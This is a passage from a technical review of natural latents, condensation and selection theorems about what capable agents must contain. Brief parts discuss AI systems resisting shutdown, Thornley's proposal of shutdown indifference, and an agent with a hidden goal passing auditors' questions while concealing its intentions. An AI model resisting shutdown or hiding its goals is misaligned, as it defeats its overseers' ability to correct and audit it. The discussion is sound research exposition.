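The looser definition, called a stochastic natural latent, requires only that once someone has seen one observable, the other adds nothing about Λ. The redundancy errors become I(Λ;X₁|X₂) and I(Λ;X₂|X₁). Under this definition, the coin's exact bias has a finite error, because each batch can add about half a bit to what the other reveals about the bias, however long the batches are. This error matters less as the batches grow, because the information they share rises from 3.9 bits with 1,000 flips each to about 8.9 bits with a million.

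But a stochastic natural latent can contain irrelevant noise. If Alice takes the ten shared bits of the earlier strings and adds the result of a private coin toss, her variable still qualifies, but Bob cannot work out the toss. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a good stochastic natural latent exists, there is also a deterministic one, which meets the original definition and is almost as good. They offered a $500 bounty for a proof in April 2025, and in August they announced that they had found one themselves, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. The deterministic latent's error would be at most about nine times the original's. They expected to base nearly all their later work on this result.

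Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen set out to improve the bound, but after about 20 hours of working through the proof they found a fatal flaw, which they describe in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*. One step replaced the latent with a random draw based on X₁ alone, supposedly without increasing the errors by much. To justify this, the proof approximated KL divergence by a simpler expression that is accurate when the ratio between two probabilities is close to 1. It scaled both probabilities towards zero to make them close, but scaling leaves their ratio unchanged, so the approximation never improves.

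Harwood and Gillen also had a counterexample in which the error grew more than tenfold, and with Lorell's help they found cases in which it grew without limit. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar counterexamples in their numerical tests but had attributed them to rounding errors. They now thought the flaw was more than 80% likely to be fatal to a large part of their theory.

A partial repair came on 31 October 2025. In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, Lorell proved that the faulty step does work with a different measure of error. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each of two distributions with their average:

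JS(P,Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q).

Its square root obeys the triangle inequality, as ordinary distances do, so errors from successive changes can be added up. With this measure, each of the new latent's errors is at most five times the sum of the old ones. KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality. It can also stay small when Q makes an event many times more likely than P does, as long as the event is rare under both, and the original argument works only if that case is ruled out. But KL divergence has a clear meaning as the loss from predicting with the wrong distribution, and Lorell was unsure whether giving it up was right.

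Harwood and Gillen kept working on the original conjecture. In numerical searches, the total error of the best deterministic latent was never more than about 1.82 times that of the best stochastic one, and they nearly proved this for pairs of fair coins. They had no promising approach to the general case, and suggested that an automated theorem prover might solve it within a year or two.

The general proof came on 11 August 2026, after Lorell had spent about a month using language models to write it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. It shows that, for any two observables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. Another researcher had already translated the conjecture into Lean independently, without AI, and the proof also settled that version. Contributors using AI models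 later reduced the constant to 698 and then to 96, and extended the result to more than two observables. One of them also proved that the constant cannot be lower than 1.948, so the searches had missed the worst cases.

The theorem has to combine the errors into one total. In the earlier example of a random bit and its copy with 11% noise, a stochastic latent that reveals the original bit 1% of the time and is otherwise blank has a mediation error of 0.495 bits and redundancy errors that add up to 0.005 bits. A constant latent has a slightly higher mediation error of 0.5 bits, and every other deterministic latent has redundancy errors of at least 0.5 bits, a hundred times those of the stochastic latent. This ratio grows without limit as the stochastic latent reveals the bit less often. However, the stochastic and constant latents both have a total error of 0.5 bits. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic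 model, found this family of counterexamples when a contributor was hoping for a stronger theorem.

The theorem's constant of 96 is too large for most practical uses. For the same two bits, a constant latent already guarantees a total error of 0.5 bits, and the theorem improves on that only if the stochastic latent's total error is below about 0.005 bits. Lorell declined to write the proof out in prose because it was so unpleasant, and another researcher plans to study it only after someone finds a small constant. Nobody has yet explained why the theorem is true.

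The published translation theorems did not depend on the mistaken proof, but Wentworth and Lorell relied on it in the online post that accompanied *Natural Latents*, where they explained why the paper used deterministic latents. Their previous paper had used stochastic latents, which required an awkward caveat on every result. They wrote that they could now drop stochastic latents without losing generality, but withdrew that claim when the proof failed. The new theorem restores the claim in a much weaker form.

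This history is fairly encouraging about the theory's standards, since outsiders checked the proof and its authors accepted the correction within days. It also shows how few people are involved. The error lasted about seven weeks in a result its authors considered foundational, until two people starting a project to learn the subject found it. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the subject has the equivalent of one to ten people working on it full-time.

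### Do different minds converge?

Wentworth and Lorell start from evidence that different minds often converge on similar concepts. Babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must already have a short list of things it could plausibly mean. Neural networks contain many features that people can interpret, and researchers can sometimes merge two networks into one that works.

The best-known evidence from AI comes from Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola, who proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024. They gave photographs to vision models and the matching captions to language models, and checked whether both kinds of model represented the same items as similar. Better language models matched the vision models more closely, but the overlap between an item's nearest neighbours in the two kinds of model reached only about 0.16, on a scale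 where 1 is complete agreement. Huh and colleagues left open whether this score reflected strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with major differences still to explain.

A 2025 experiment by Rishi Jha, Collin Zhang, Vitaly Shmatikov and John Morris tested translation more directly. Text models represent a passage as a long list of numbers, and different models produce different lists for the same passage. The researchers trained a program to convert one model's lists into another's without ever showing it the same passage in both forms. Its translations had a cosine similarity to the correct lists as high as 0.92, where 1 means the two lists point in exactly the same direction. This would be impossible if the models organized their representations in unrelated ways.

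Neither result shows that the world itself forces minds to agree. The models learned from similar human data with similar methods, and either could explain the agreement. Liu Ziyin and Isaac Chuang show how much the method can matter. They explain a proof that two deep linear networks of a certain type, trained by stochastic gradient descent, will learn the same representation in every pair of layers, apart from a rotation. This holds even if the networks have different sizes and learn from different data. Most of the solutions with the lowest possible loss lack this property, so the agreement comes from the training method. They also identify at least six ways in which the agreement can break down.

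Jenner and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Bilal Chughtai, Chan and Neel Nanda in which networks learned to combine the elements of mathematical groups. The networks learned different representations even when they had the same architecture and received the same data in the same order. Animals are better evidence about convergence in one respect, because they were not trained with gradient descent. Fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques all have neurons that respond to edges at particular angles. But some mammals arrange these neurons in pinwheel patterns and others do not, so brains may converge more in what they compute than in how their neurons are arranged.

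These findings make some version of the hypothesis plausible, but they are much weaker evidence for the theory of natural latents, because similarity scores do not measure mediation or redundancy. Two networks could represent a concept in very similar ways even if it is not a natural latent.

### Objections to the mathematics

Jenner and colleagues reviewed the theory as it stood in early 2023, when its main results were about information that survives over infinite distances. They objected that few useful concepts describe such information. A gear's speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but has no detectable effect in another galaxy.

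Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had hoped for such a theory himself, reached a similar conclusion after long discussions with Wentworth. Without nearly perfect knowledge of a gas's starting conditions, even a superintelligence can predict the velocity of one molecule after a long time only as a probability distribution that depends on the average energy. It would therefore have to share the concept of energy with people. Soares wanted to know whether "window" and "tree" are anything like energy, but Wentworth's theorem required infinitely many variables. The world has only finitely many windows, and Soares could not find a version of the theorem that was useful for them.

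Wentworth agreed that the theory needed finite approximations, and later admitted they were harder to find than he had expected. The 2025 paper largely answers this objection, since its theorems apply to two observables and give errors in bits. Soares's larger question remains open because nobody has shown that ordinary concepts have small errors.

Another objection from Jenner and colleagues still applies in full. Information theory measures whether one variable determines another, not how hard the calculation is. A one-way permutation, for example, scrambles a message in a way that is easy to perform but practically impossible to reverse. The scrambled message contains all the information in the original but is useless to a reader. Similarly, Bob's latent could determine Alice's even if no computer could carry out the translation. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to read an AI's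 concepts. Wentworth accepted the point and said it had become his main topic of work.

The theory also depends on how someone divides the world into variables. Suppose two particles are always either both to the left of a line or both to the right. Each particle's position reveals which side they are on, so that information is redundant. A physicist could instead describe the same particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them. Only the centre of mass would then reveal the side, so the information would no longer be redundant. Wentworth replied that physics provides a preferred division, because things mostly affect their immediate neighbours and an agent's senses do not normally combine information from distant places. The critics were not convinced, because the centre of mass of many particles is a reasonable variable that combines such information. The translation theorem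 avoids this dispute by assuming that Alice and Bob already agree on the observables, which is a strong assumption to make about an AI whose concepts are unfamiliar.

Jenner and colleagues also noted that no theorem showed that minds will use redundant information, that this information comes in discrete pieces, or that the summaries are small. The 2025 paper gives only an informal argument for the first claim. A system with limited memory has a reason to use the smallest variable that mediates, and a system with unreliable inputs has a reason to use information that many of those inputs share. A natural latent is both the smallest mediator and the largest redundant variable, so both kinds of system might end up using it.

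### Can anything be a natural latent?

Another complaint is that the definition counts arbitrary things as natural latents. If Alice paints a random pattern of green lines and Bob copies it, the pattern is a natural latent of the two paintings, although no one would call it a natural concept.

One defender replied that the arbitrary part is the choice of paintings. If many artists adopted Alice's lines and business owners became especially fond of them, we could learn something about a person from seeing the pattern on their wall, and a concept for it would be worth having. This seems right, but it implies that being a natural latent is not enough to make something a useful concept. A theory also has to explain which groups of observables are worth considering.

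Everyday concepts raise a related difficulty. Fir trees share many features that acacias lack. A latent for all trees would have to include these features to make the firs independent of one another, but then nobody could infer it from an acacia. "Tree" is therefore not a natural latent of individual trees. The defender suggested that it might be a natural latent of kinds of tree, with "fir" and "acacia" as the observables. On this view, human concepts are built from several levels of natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell also see natural latents as a foundation for richer structures, but the translation theorem covers only single latents.

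### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, handles several levels from the start. Abram Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains it by contrasting it with Shannon's information theory. An efficient code makes the whole message as short as possible, but a reader usually has to decode all of it to use any of it. Condensation instead minimizes how much someone has to look up to answer particular questions.

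Demski compares this to an information desk with a set of notebooks, each labelled with the questions it helps to answer. When visitors ask questions, a clerk fetches every notebook with a matching label, and the goal is to fetch as little text as possible. If everything is in one notebook, the clerk has to fetch all of it each time. If each question has its own notebook, the clerk fetches the same material more than once when a visitor asks several questions whose answers overlap. The best arrangement puts shared material into separate notebooks.

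Suppose the answers to three questions have 5 bits in common, the first two answers share another 3 bits, and each answer has 10 bits of its own. A single notebook would hold all 38 bits. If there are separate notebooks for the bits common to all three answers, the bits shared only by the first two, and the bits unique to each, a clerk needs only 18 bits to answer the first question, 15 to answer the third and 38 to answer all of them. Each total equals the entropy of the answers requested, which is the minimum number of bits possible.

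This example has no exact natural latent for all three answers. Given the 5 bits common to all three, the first two answers are still related because they share 3 more bits. Adding those 3 bits gives a variable that can't be fully recovered from the third answer. Condensation keeps the 5 bits and the 3 bits as separate variables, much as people have separate concepts for "tree" and "fir".

Eisenstat proved that any two nearly optimal condensations of the same material have approximately matching concepts. In 2026 Jeremy Gillen and a colleague showed that any natural latent, in Wentworth and Lorell's theory, provides a condensation with at most twice the error, and that the agreement theorem for exact natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's. Eisenstat's theorem guarantees slightly less, because a variable in one person's condensation may correspond to a combination of variables in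 the other's, including some from higher levels.

Condensation comes closer to Shannon's method, since it starts with a practical quantity to minimize and derives the structure from it. But entropy is only a lower bound on that quantity, and for many datasets no arrangement reaches it. In Shannon's problem, codes for long enough messages can always get arbitrarily close to the bound. Condensation has no such theorem, so when no perfect arrangement exists, we can't tell from the bound how good the best one is. Agreement can also fail in those cases, because two people may organize the same material in different but equally good ways.

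### Looking for a natural latent in a network

Wentworth originally wanted a tool that would find the abstractions in any system, so that he could check whether different networks learn the same ones. The obvious calculation is infeasible because it requires too many probabilities. Describing how 100 small patches of a wooden chair relate, even with only two possible states per patch, would take a table of 2^100 probabilities. Much of the theory began as an attempt to find a shorter calculation.

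By early 2023, Wentworth had run some simple checks on networks that classify handwritten digits. Jenner and colleagues found it worrying that a mainly empirical hypothesis had no major tests after nearly two years. Wentworth replied that he ran experiments when they helped him find the right theory, and cared less about producing results to convince others. As of late 2026, there still seems to be no published case in which someone extracted a natural latent from a large network, measured its errors and used it for anything. The quantities are precisely defined, but people have calculated them mostly for coins and small tables of probabilities.

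Researchers could test this with current methods. Wentworth and Lorell note that stochastic natural latents are fairly easy to look for in data, because they involve three variables, each of which makes the other two independent. Researchers could take the two halves of many documents as the observables and look for a variable inside a language model that nearly meets these conditions. They could then check whether a second, separately trained model contains the same variable, and whether the errors measured in the first model predict how well the variable translates. For engineering, the important comparison would be with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled examples to read a concept from a network's activity. If small mediation and redundancy errors predicted which concepts' probes keep working on unfamiliar inputs, where probes often fail, people who monitor AI systems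 would have a reason to measure those errors.

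## Selection theorems and what capable agents must contain

A selection theorem is a proof that any system selected for good performance of some kind must have a certain structure. The selection could be evolution, market competition or neural network training. John Wentworth proposed a programme of such theorems in 2021. Each one is like a converse in information theory, because it shows that no system can perform well without the structure. Such theorems are attractive for alignment because developers train AI systems without knowing in advance what will form inside them.

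The programme has many theorems but no single theory. The theorems use different definitions of agents, performance and structure, and no central quantity connects their results. Their shared pattern is that an agent may need very little structure to succeed at one narrow task but needs a lot to succeed at a wide enough range of tasks.

### Coherence arguments

According to the best-known older arguments of this form, which concern goals, a capable agent will act as if it maximizes expected utility, the average of some numerical score over the possible outcomes, because agents that don't will lose out. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a cent for each improvement. Starting with A, they pay to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A, and end up with A again and three cents less. No numerical score can rank options in a circle, so an agent that maximizes such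 a score avoids this loss.

In the 2023 essay "There are no coherence theorems", the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that no theorem shows that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid losing out. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms acts as if it maximizes expected utility, but they did not prove that an agent who breaks an axiom must lose out. Thornley's main example is the completeness axiom, which requires that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

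Suppose an agent has no preference between a job in Paris and a job in Rome, and an extra dollar from the Rome employer doesn't change that. No utility function describes these preferences, because Paris would need the same score as both Rome offers, and the offer with the extra dollar scores higher than the one without it. The agent might swap Rome with the dollar for Paris, and then Paris for Rome without the dollar, ending up a dollar poorer. It can avoid this loss by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down.

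Wentworth and Lorell replied in "Why Not Subagents?" (2023) that an agent with incomplete preferences resembles a committee whose members can each veto a trade, and that the members would gain by making a deal in advance. Suppose one possible trade would give the first member 3 points and take 1 from the second, and an equally likely trade would do the reverse. With vetoes, neither trade happens. If the members agree beforehand to allow both, each expects to gain 1 point, and the committee acts more like a single maximizer. This pushes agents towards complete preferences, but only if they can foresee their trades and commit themselves. Thornley has proposed training AI systems to have no preference between earlier and later shutdown, a form of incomplete preferences, in the hope that they will not resist being shut down.

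Even a valid theorem would imply little unless it restricted what utility can depend on. Rohin Shah pointed out in 2018 that a robot that only twitches maximizes a utility function that gives 1 to histories containing exactly those twitches and 0 to all others. Beliefs raise a similar problem. Leonard Savage's theorem of the 1950s derives both an agent's beliefs and its utilities from its choices. But Richens, Abel and colleagues observe in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that beliefs and utilities can be assigned even to an agent that acts at random. Beliefs derived this way therefore need not match the world.

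### The good regulator theorem

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Their regulator observes a system's state and acts to make some outcome as predictable as possible, meaning it has the lowest possible entropy. They proved that the simplest regulators that achieve this always respond to the same state with the same action, and they counted this mapping from states to actions as a model.

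Suppose the state is 0, 1 or 2, and the outcome is the remainder when the state plus the action is divided by 3. A regulator can hold the outcome at 0 by choosing action 0 in state 0, action 2 in state 1 and action 1 in state 2, and anyone who sees its action can work out the state. Now suppose the outcome depends only on the action. The regulator can choose action 0 every time, and by Conant and Ashby's definition this is still a model of the system. For this reason, Richens and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's theorem as evidence of world models.

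In the repair Wentworth published in 2021, the regulator must store a summary of its observations before it receives one of many possible tasks. To do as well as possible on all of them, it must store enough to determine the probability of every state of the system. For example, someone who will bet on rain at even odds needs to remember only whether rain is more likely than not, but if they won't learn the odds until later, they need to remember the actual probability.

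Engineers do use one theorem of this family, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved for linear control systems in 1976. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) cites it. Roughly, if a controller fully cancels a persistent disturbance even when its designers have some details of the system slightly wrong, it must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. For example, a cruise control that adds push only in proportion to the current speed error will always climb a hill of constant slope slightly too slowly, because with no error it would add no push. It needs a component that adds up past errors, and this running total settles at the extra push the hill requires. Engineers used such components long before 1976, but the principle also shows what to add for other disturbances, such as an oscillator for a steady vibration.

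### Robustness and causal knowledge

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind proved in 2024 that an agent that adapts well to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. They represent the environment as a causal network, in which each variable depends on its direct causes. The agent receives a description of an intervention on this network and returns a policy with small regret (shortfall from the best possible policy).

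Suppose an agent carries an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not, and the natural probability of rain is p. A questioner tells it that something will force rain with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone, so the total probability of rain is q + (1 − q)p. If the agent starts carrying the umbrella when q passes 0.286, the total must equal one half there, which gives p = 0.3. The questioner can also intervene on other variables to find the causes of rain, then their causes, and so on.

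For almost all worlds that meet the theorem's assumptions, an optimal agent's answers determine the causal graph and the probabilities of everything that influences its utility. If the agent has a little regret, its answers reveal only part of the graph, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret. One severe assumption is that the agent's action does not affect its utility by changing any of the other variables. The theorem therefore covers someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but not whether to seed the clouds. It also assumes that the agent receives an exact description of each change, whereas a real agent would have to detect the change itself.

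### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

The 2025 theorem of Richens and colleagues covers agents that change their environment. The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and p is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. These probabilities never change, and the agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. The agent accepts goals and follows a deterministic policy.

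A goal of depth n is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent has failure rate δ if its chance of achieving each goal of that depth is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its policy then determines an estimate p̂ of every transition probability, with

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof gives a method for finding p̂. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with probability 0.3. A questioner gives a robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can step left, then press the button 50 times and have the door open at most k times, or it can step right, then press the button 50 times and have the door open more than k times. Both options require the same 50 presses, so the robot's first step is a bet on whether the door will open more than k times. The questioner raises k until the robot switches from right to left.

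With k = 14, the chance of more than 14 openings is 55%, so an optimal robot steps right. With k = 15, the chance of at most 15 is 57%, so it steps left. The estimate is (15 − ½)/50, or 0.29. A robot with a failure rate of 50% may choose the less likely option if its chance is at least half the other's, so it could switch at 14, 15 or 16. This gives an estimate between 0.27 and 0.31. The theorem's looser bound allows an error of 0.09 in this case.

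The table gives the bound for a transition with p = 0.5. Each attempt uses two subgoals and the first step uses one, so a goal with 50 attempts has depth 101.

| Goal depth | δ = 10% | δ = 50% | δ = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.075 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.024 | 0.032 | 0.071 |
| 10,001 | 0.0075 | 0.010 | 0.022 |

The bound is less informative for rare events. For a transition that happens once in a thousand attempts, the error bound at depth 101 and δ = 10% is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself, so the agent might treat the event as impossible. Guaranteeing an error below 0.0005 would require goals of depth about 8,900. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting world models from capable agents to check whether plans are safe, but the accidents such a check most needs to include are often rare.

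The paper also proves that the theorem needs goals with more than one step. If every action has the same effect, any choice is optimal for goals that concern only the next state. The policy of an agent that is perfect at such goals may therefore place no limit on the transition probabilities.

The experiments used a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and a simplified version of the method. Agents learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. At the greatest goal depth, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.155 for the least experienced agents and 0.031 for the most experienced. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's premise, but the average error still fell at roughly the rate the theorem would predict as agents mastered deeper goals.

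This suggests that the method tolerates uneven agents, but it is weak evidence about what agents contain, because the researchers had built each agent to estimate an explicit model from its experience and plan with it. For the least experienced agents, raising the depth from 10 to 600 lowered the error only from 0.171 to 0.155, presumably because deeper questions could only recover those agents' inaccurate models more precisely. A more informative test would use an agent trained without any explicit model.

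### How long the premise can hold

The bound suggests that deep enough goals can reveal an agent's model to any accuracy, provided the agent's failure rate stays below some fixed level under 100%. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this condition fails for any suboptimal deterministic policy that depends only on the goal and the current state. For any failure rate below 100%, such a policy does worse on some deep enough goal, because small shortfalls multiply. For example, an agent that achieves each subgoal with 99% of the best possible probability has less than 1% of the best chance of achieving 500 in a row. A real agent's failure rate therefore tends to rise with depth, so the agent is unlikely to stay in one column of the table.

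Lu and colleagues instead ask which individual transitions an agent has mastered. If its failure rate is below one half on goals that isolate a single transition, their bound is

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p) / (1 − 2δ).

For p = 0.5, δ = 10% and n = 100, this gives 0.037, half the earlier bound. However, the second term doesn't shrink as goals get deeper, so the earlier bound is better beyond a depth of about 500.

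In a maze with 625 cells, agents reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both lay at transitions that had passed the test. They often got stuck in loops when their targets, a pen and some paper, lay at transitions that had failed it. The test would be useful for deciding where to trust an agent, but it requires the true value of p or a good estimate of it. Auditors could therefore use it to check an agent's knowledge against their own, but not to learn facts that only the agent knows.

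The same paper also gives a lower bound. If an agent falls short on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the world in which its behaviour looks competent, and the difference between that model and the true one shrinks only as 1/n. Lu and colleagues conclude that their 1/n rate is the best possible. But the two bounds don't match as Shannon's do, because the upper bound applies to agents that succeed at the goals and the lower bound to agents that fail at them.

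### Randomness, hidden states and memory

Many AI systems choose partly at random and see only part of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that randomize, provided that their failure rate is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that chose its first step by tossing a coin, and did everything else perfectly, would succeed half the time on every button question, yet its choices would reveal nothing. The paper also simplifies the questions. The goal "at most 15 openings in 50 attempts" covers trillions of possible sequences, but the extended theorem requires an agent to handle only goals that offer a choice of two.

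Nayebi replaced the worst-case failure rate with an average over many questions. Each question is a bet between two options whose chances add up to 1. If the better option has probability ½ + m and the agent puts probability w on the worse one, its proportional loss is

δ = w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

On a bet with an 80% favourite, an average loss of 5% means that the agent backs the wrong side less than 7% of the time. An agent with low regret must therefore get most clear bets right, though it can often be wrong on nearly even ones. In a fully observed environment, only part of the resulting bound on the average error of the recovered probabilities shrinks with depth. With 10,000 attempts per question and an average loss of 2%, the bound is about 0.05.

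When the agent cannot see the whole state, bets at even odds reveal only whether a probability is above or below 50%. Nayebi estimates the probability itself by asking the agent to choose between a bet on the event and a lottery with a known chance of winning, then varying that chance. With K lotteries and an average loss of δ, the mean squared error is at most 2δ + 1/(4K²). Ten lotteries and a loss of 1% give a typical error of up to 0.15, so the bound guarantees useful precision only when the agent's average loss is very small.

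The theorem about memory is the most distinctive of these results. Suppose a robot faces a closed door that it either locked or left unlocked earlier, and the door opens 10% of the time in the first case and 90% in the second. If the robot's memory is the same in both cases, it must make the same bet in both. Averaged over the two cases, it wins half the time, which is 44% below the best possible rate of 90%. Any agent that wins more than half the time on average must remember something about what it did. Designers could use this kind of calculation to measure how much performance an agent loses when its memory leaves out a particular distinction.

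Nayebi derives several further results from this one. If the tests come in separate blocks, the agent must keep the distinctions that each block requires, which Nayebi calls informational modularity. The agent doesn't need separate modules, since a single undivided memory could keep all the distinctions. If conditions change in ways that reverse the right bet, the agent must track the conditions. Nayebi compares this tracking to a basic function of emotion but makes no claim about feelings. Two agents that keep only the distinctions their bets require must have equivalent memories. This resembles the convergence that natural latents are meant to explain, but it follows mostly from the assumption that both agents discard everything else.

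### How many bits a policy carries

An agent that pursues only one goal need not know all the transition probabilities, so it makes sense to ask how much it must know. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, gave an exact answer for one case. The environment has n states and m actions, and every possible list of transition probabilities is equally likely beforehand. The agent sees the current state and follows a deterministic, memoryless policy that maximizes a reward depending only on the state. As long as the reward is not the same in every state, the mutual information between the environment and the optimal policy is exactly

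I = n log₂ m bits.

An agent with m choices in each of n states has mⁿ possible policies. Swapping the effects of two actions in one state turns an environment where one policy is best into an equally likely environment where another is best, so every policy is optimal in the same share of environments. Since ties have probability zero, learning which policy is optimal narrows the set of possible environments by a factor of mⁿ. The result holds for average reward, discounted reward and total reward over a fixed time, with a minor condition if that time is a single step.

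With 20 states and 5 actions, the policy carries 46.4 bits. The environment has 1,900 independent probabilities, so recording even one binary digit for each would take 1,900 bits. The knowledge behind a single goal can therefore be a small part of what there is to know about the environment. The formula holds only if the observer starts out not knowing what each action does. Someone who already knows what a brake pedal does learns less from watching a driver use it. Harwood and colleagues leave open how many bits a policy carries if it is only nearly optimal, which is the case that matters for real systems.

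An earlier theorem relates information to performance at every level. In work published in 2000, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, considered a controller that tries to reduce the entropy of a system in one step. They proved that

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C),

where ΔH(closed) is the reduction by a controller that observes the system, ΔH(open) is the most that any controller can achieve without observing it, and I(X;C) is the mutual information between the system's state and the controller's. Each bit of observation therefore buys at most one extra bit of control. Their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, explains that ΔH(open) has to cover every possible starting distribution, because an observation changes the distribution that the controller faces.

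A controller can reach this limit. Suppose the system is a random bit and the only actions are to leave it alone or flip it. If the controller can't see the bit, it cannot reduce the bit's entropy. If it can, it can flip every 1 to 0, which removes one bit of entropy using one bit of information. The theorem also implies that if uncertainty about a chaotic system doubles at every step whatever the controller does, the sensor must have a capacity of at least 1 bit per step just to keep the system in place.

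Touchette and Lloyd count the bits a sensor supplies about the system's current state while the controller is running, whereas Harwood and colleagues count the bits about the environment's laws that an observer could read off a finished policy. Touchette and Lloyd's theorem comes much closer to Shannon's standard, since it includes a barrier, a case that reaches it, and advice about sensors. Harwood and colleagues' theorem has a precise quantity, but nobody has yet shown how an agent's reward falls as the number of bits decreases.

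### What "contains a world model" means

A very long table could list the robot's correct action for every button question at every stage. The table would satisfy the premise of the 2025 theorem for those questions, and a questioner could recover the door's probability from it. But no part of the table predicts anything or plans ahead. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that a policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one. So "contains a world model" means that someone can recover the model by questioning the policy.

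The recovery theorems place no limit on memory, so they do not prove that an agent contains more than such a table. There is still a good informal reason to expect more, because the table would be enormous and a system with limited memory would do better to store each probability once and work out its answers. The questioner also has to supply the list of states and actions, so the recovered model uses the questioner's concepts, which may differ from the agent's. The method therefore does not solve the translation problem that natural latents address.

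Researchers who study the insides of networks can go further by looking for a network's representation of, say, the position in a board game, changing that representation, and checking whether the network's moves change to match. Because a network's policy is a function of its internal activity, the 2025 theorem guarantees that this activity carries the information, though not necessarily in a form that anyone can find.

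### Today's agents

AI agents that browse the web or write software do not meet the premises of the 2025 theorem. They see only part of their environment, which people keep changing. They can also delete files and send money, while the theorem requires that an agent can always return to any earlier state. This requirement excludes irreversible mistakes, as do the learning guarantees of infra-Bayesianism. The theorem's goals are also unnatural, since few people need an agent that can repeat one step hundreds of times and bet correctly on the count. The later theorems remove some of these conditions, but none removes them all.

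Scale is a further obstacle. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities. Estimating each to within a fiftieth takes about six questions if each question halves the range, so estimating them all takes about 12,000. A million states and 100 actions would give 10¹⁴ probabilities. Anyone applying the method to a language model would have to choose a few important transitions, as Lu and colleagues do.

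As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a use of the extraction method on a large model. But the theorem has influenced how people justify their work. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites it as proof that general agents need world models, then trains language models to simulate the environments in which agents operate. The theorem only weakly supports this engineering decision, because if every sufficiently capable agent must learn a world model anyway, developers could also leave training to produce one. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) still lists three main approaches, one of which is to learn a policy directly from demonstrations, without an explicit world model.

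### Models without goals

Alignment researchers most need to know what an agent is trying to do, but the theorems about world models assume that the agent's goal is already known. Richens and colleagues describe three related problems. Planning starts from a model and a goal and finds a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a policy and a model and infers the goal. Their own method starts from a policy and a goal and recovers the model. It works only if the agent really pursues the goals that the questioner sets. An agent with a hidden goal might answer every question correctly because doing so served that goal, and the questioner would learn about the environment but nothing about the agent's intentions.

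The coherence arguments do address goals, but they are the weakest results in the programme, and even if they succeeded, they would show only that an agent has some utility function, not which one. The formula for the bits in a policy doesn't distinguish between goals either. It gives n log₂ m for every non-constant reward, so an agent with a harmful goal carries exactly as much information about the world as an agent with a good one.

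## How to tell a foundation from a niche formalism

All five candidates have definitions and theorems, but so do many theories that nobody outside a small group ever used. To tell a foundation from a niche formalism early, we need signs that appear before a theory is widely adopted. Information theory is useful for finding them because people recorded what they thought of it at the time. But we can't tell from one success which of its early features mattered, so this section also considers a theory whose theorems turned out not to cover the systems people built, and a definition that a government adopted within fifteen years.

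### The early reception of Shannon's theory

Joseph Doob, a leading probability theorist, reviewed Shannon's article in 1949. Most of the review is a careful summary, but Doob complains that the discussion is suggestive rather than mathematical and that "it is not always clear that the author's mathematical intentions are honorable". The American Mathematical Society's *Happy Birthday, Claude Shannon* (2016) reprints the review.

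He had a point about rigour. Pierce (1973), in *The Early Days of Information Theory*, writes that mathematicians began to look for more satisfactory proofs only in 1953, when Brockway McMillan and Aleksandr Khinchin published theirs. Varshney (2004), in *Engineering Theory and Mathematics in the Early Development of Information Theory*, recounts that Edgar Gilbert of Bell Laboratories objected in 1952 that Shannon's theorem limited only the average chance of error, so a telephone system could meet that limit and still get a few particular numbers wrong most of the time. Partly in response, Jacob Wolfowitz proved a version in 1957 that limits the chance of error for every codeword.

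Doob was still unimpressed ten years after his review. His *Editorial* (Doob, 1959) remarks on how few theoretical results there were, and finds it extraordinary that work on the mathematical basis seemed to have no effect on the applications. This suggests that the lack of rigour had not held users back, and that in 1948 it was a poor guide to the theory's future.

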